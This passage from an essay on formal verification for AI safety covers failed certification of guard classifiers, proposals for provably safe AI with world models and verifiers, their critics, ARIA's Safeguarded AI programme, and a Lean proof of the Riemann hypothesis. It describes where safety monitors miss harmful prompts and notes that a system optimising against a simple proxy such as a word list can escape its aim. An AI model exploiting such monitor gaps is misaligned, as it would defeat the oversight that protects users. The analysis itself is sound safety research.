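No grammar or formula can recognise a harmful sentence, so developers often use a guard classifier, a second model that reads prompts or answers and blocks the harmful ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for formal guarantees for three guards they had trained, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

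They analysed only the last step of each guard. The transformer turns a prompt into one vector $x$, and the final layer computes $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. The guard flags the prompt if the result is high enough. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through each guard and drew a box around the resulting vectors, rotated to fit them closely. If coordinate $i$ of the box runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lowest result anywhere in the box is exactly

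$$\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

If this is above the guard's threshold, the guard provably flags every point in the box. The calculation takes one pass through the coordinates, even for the 8-billion-parameter model.

No guard received a certificate of this kind, because every box failed, and so did every attempt to use several smaller boxes. Kezins and colleagues found that some of the 10,000 prompts themselves had scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. They take this to confirm that the failures are real. It also means the proof added little, since a box that contains a missed prompt can't pass, and running the prompts would have been enough to reveal the misses.

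The sample of toxic prompts is the only link between the boxes and real text. The embedding gap remains, because nobody can convert a point inside a box back into text. New toxic prompts may also fall outside the boxes. For the Llama guard, a single box drawn around 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23 of the 100 that the researchers had held back.

A second method fitted bell-shaped distributions to the same vectors and calculated how much of each distribution the guard would flag. At the normal threshold, this was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted distributions and are a poor guide to how the guards treat real prompts. GPT-2 had the highest percentage but was the least accurate of the three on 200 test examples (80%, compared with 90% for BERT and 98.5% for Llama). A guard may still block many harmful outputs, but it can't serve as the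 proved monitor in a Simplex design.

### Can anyone write down what "safe" means?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want proofs of safety for AI systems in general. In *Provably safe systems*, they propose that AI should discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as conventional code with a machine-checkable proof attached. Hardware would run only code that comes with such a proof. Checking a proof takes little compute and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated tool turned a network that adds numbers into Python code, which the researchers then proved correct for all numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most deployed code won't be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify, so their plan would replace the deployed language model rather than certify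 it.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, allow the AI system itself to be opaque but surround it with a world model that predicts the effects of its outputs, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. The speed checker is a small example. Its world model is the stopping-distance formula with its values for $r$ and $b$, its specification is that the car must be able to stop in the clear distance, and the proof is a few lines of algebra.

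The guarantee can't be stronger than the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The speed checker makes 36,000 checks per hour, so even with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the property is guaranteed to hold for one hour with a probability of only 96.5%. Limiting the risk to $10^{-5}$ per hour would require an $\varepsilon$ of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

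Dickson replies in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this addressed bugs in the code and didn't prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of such missions to software. The threats that worry safety researchers most are even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes, and the data needed to start simulating a human body don't exist.

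One commenter calls this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Omohundro replies in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. Another commenter accepts this for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects elsewhere. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would first require a description of every such bug. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports verified software but argues that it can't replace other work on AI safety.

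Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the point about complexity by saying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. That is right, but explicit assumptions can still be false. They also concede much of the point about specifications, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden words, may stop matching the real aim once a system optimises against it.

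The two sides disagree less about certification than they appear to. Both accept proofs about narrow functions with measurable variables, such as braking distance, and neither has a formal definition of harmful advice that a verifier could use. An applicant could therefore prove that an assistant never names a runway missing from the airport's database, but not that its explanation of a weather report won't mislead a tired pilot.

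### What the provable-safety programme has built

Dalrymple later launched Safeguarded AI at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The programme's founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

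The £59 million programme has changed focus. In ARIA (2025), an interview published in November, Dalrymple says a planned machine-learning phase was stopped because ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the capabilities the phase was meant to develop. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says the £18 million for that phase went to software tools instead, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for real software and hardware. The programme ends in late 2027.

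Although these projects use AI to verify software and don't verify the AI itself, verified software could help with a Simplex design. Ammann cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, which withstood sustained attacks in tests that included a crewed helicopter. A kernel like this could keep a language model from overwriting the checker's memory. Ammann's thesis still includes, as a possible later application, a main controller with a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour is certified. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend the same arrangement in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, but the paper is a research agenda, and it lists writing specifications and building faithful abstractions among the unsolved problems.

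### Longer proofs, same specification

Proofs are becoming much easier to produce. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, about 260 times as many as the proof of Vosti's engine. Another Lean project took 240 million lines to check the hypothesis up to a height of 100 million (theHigherGeometer, 2026).

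People didn't have to read the Lean proof's 17 million lines to trust them. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four criteria for accepting the proof. The first is that the formal statement really expresses the Riemann hypothesis, which people had to check by reading it. Experts had already vetted the statement, because Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal version before anyone had a proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

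Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis meant. No comparable statement exists for "this assistant gives safe advice", and a longer proof can't supply one. Ammann expects that as proofs grow, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check. Making proofs easier to produce also can't establish a property that is false, as it was for the guard classifiers. It should help most with the conventional parts of a system, such as the inference engine, the grammar mask and the speed checker, though a proof about the checker would still assume the value of $b$.
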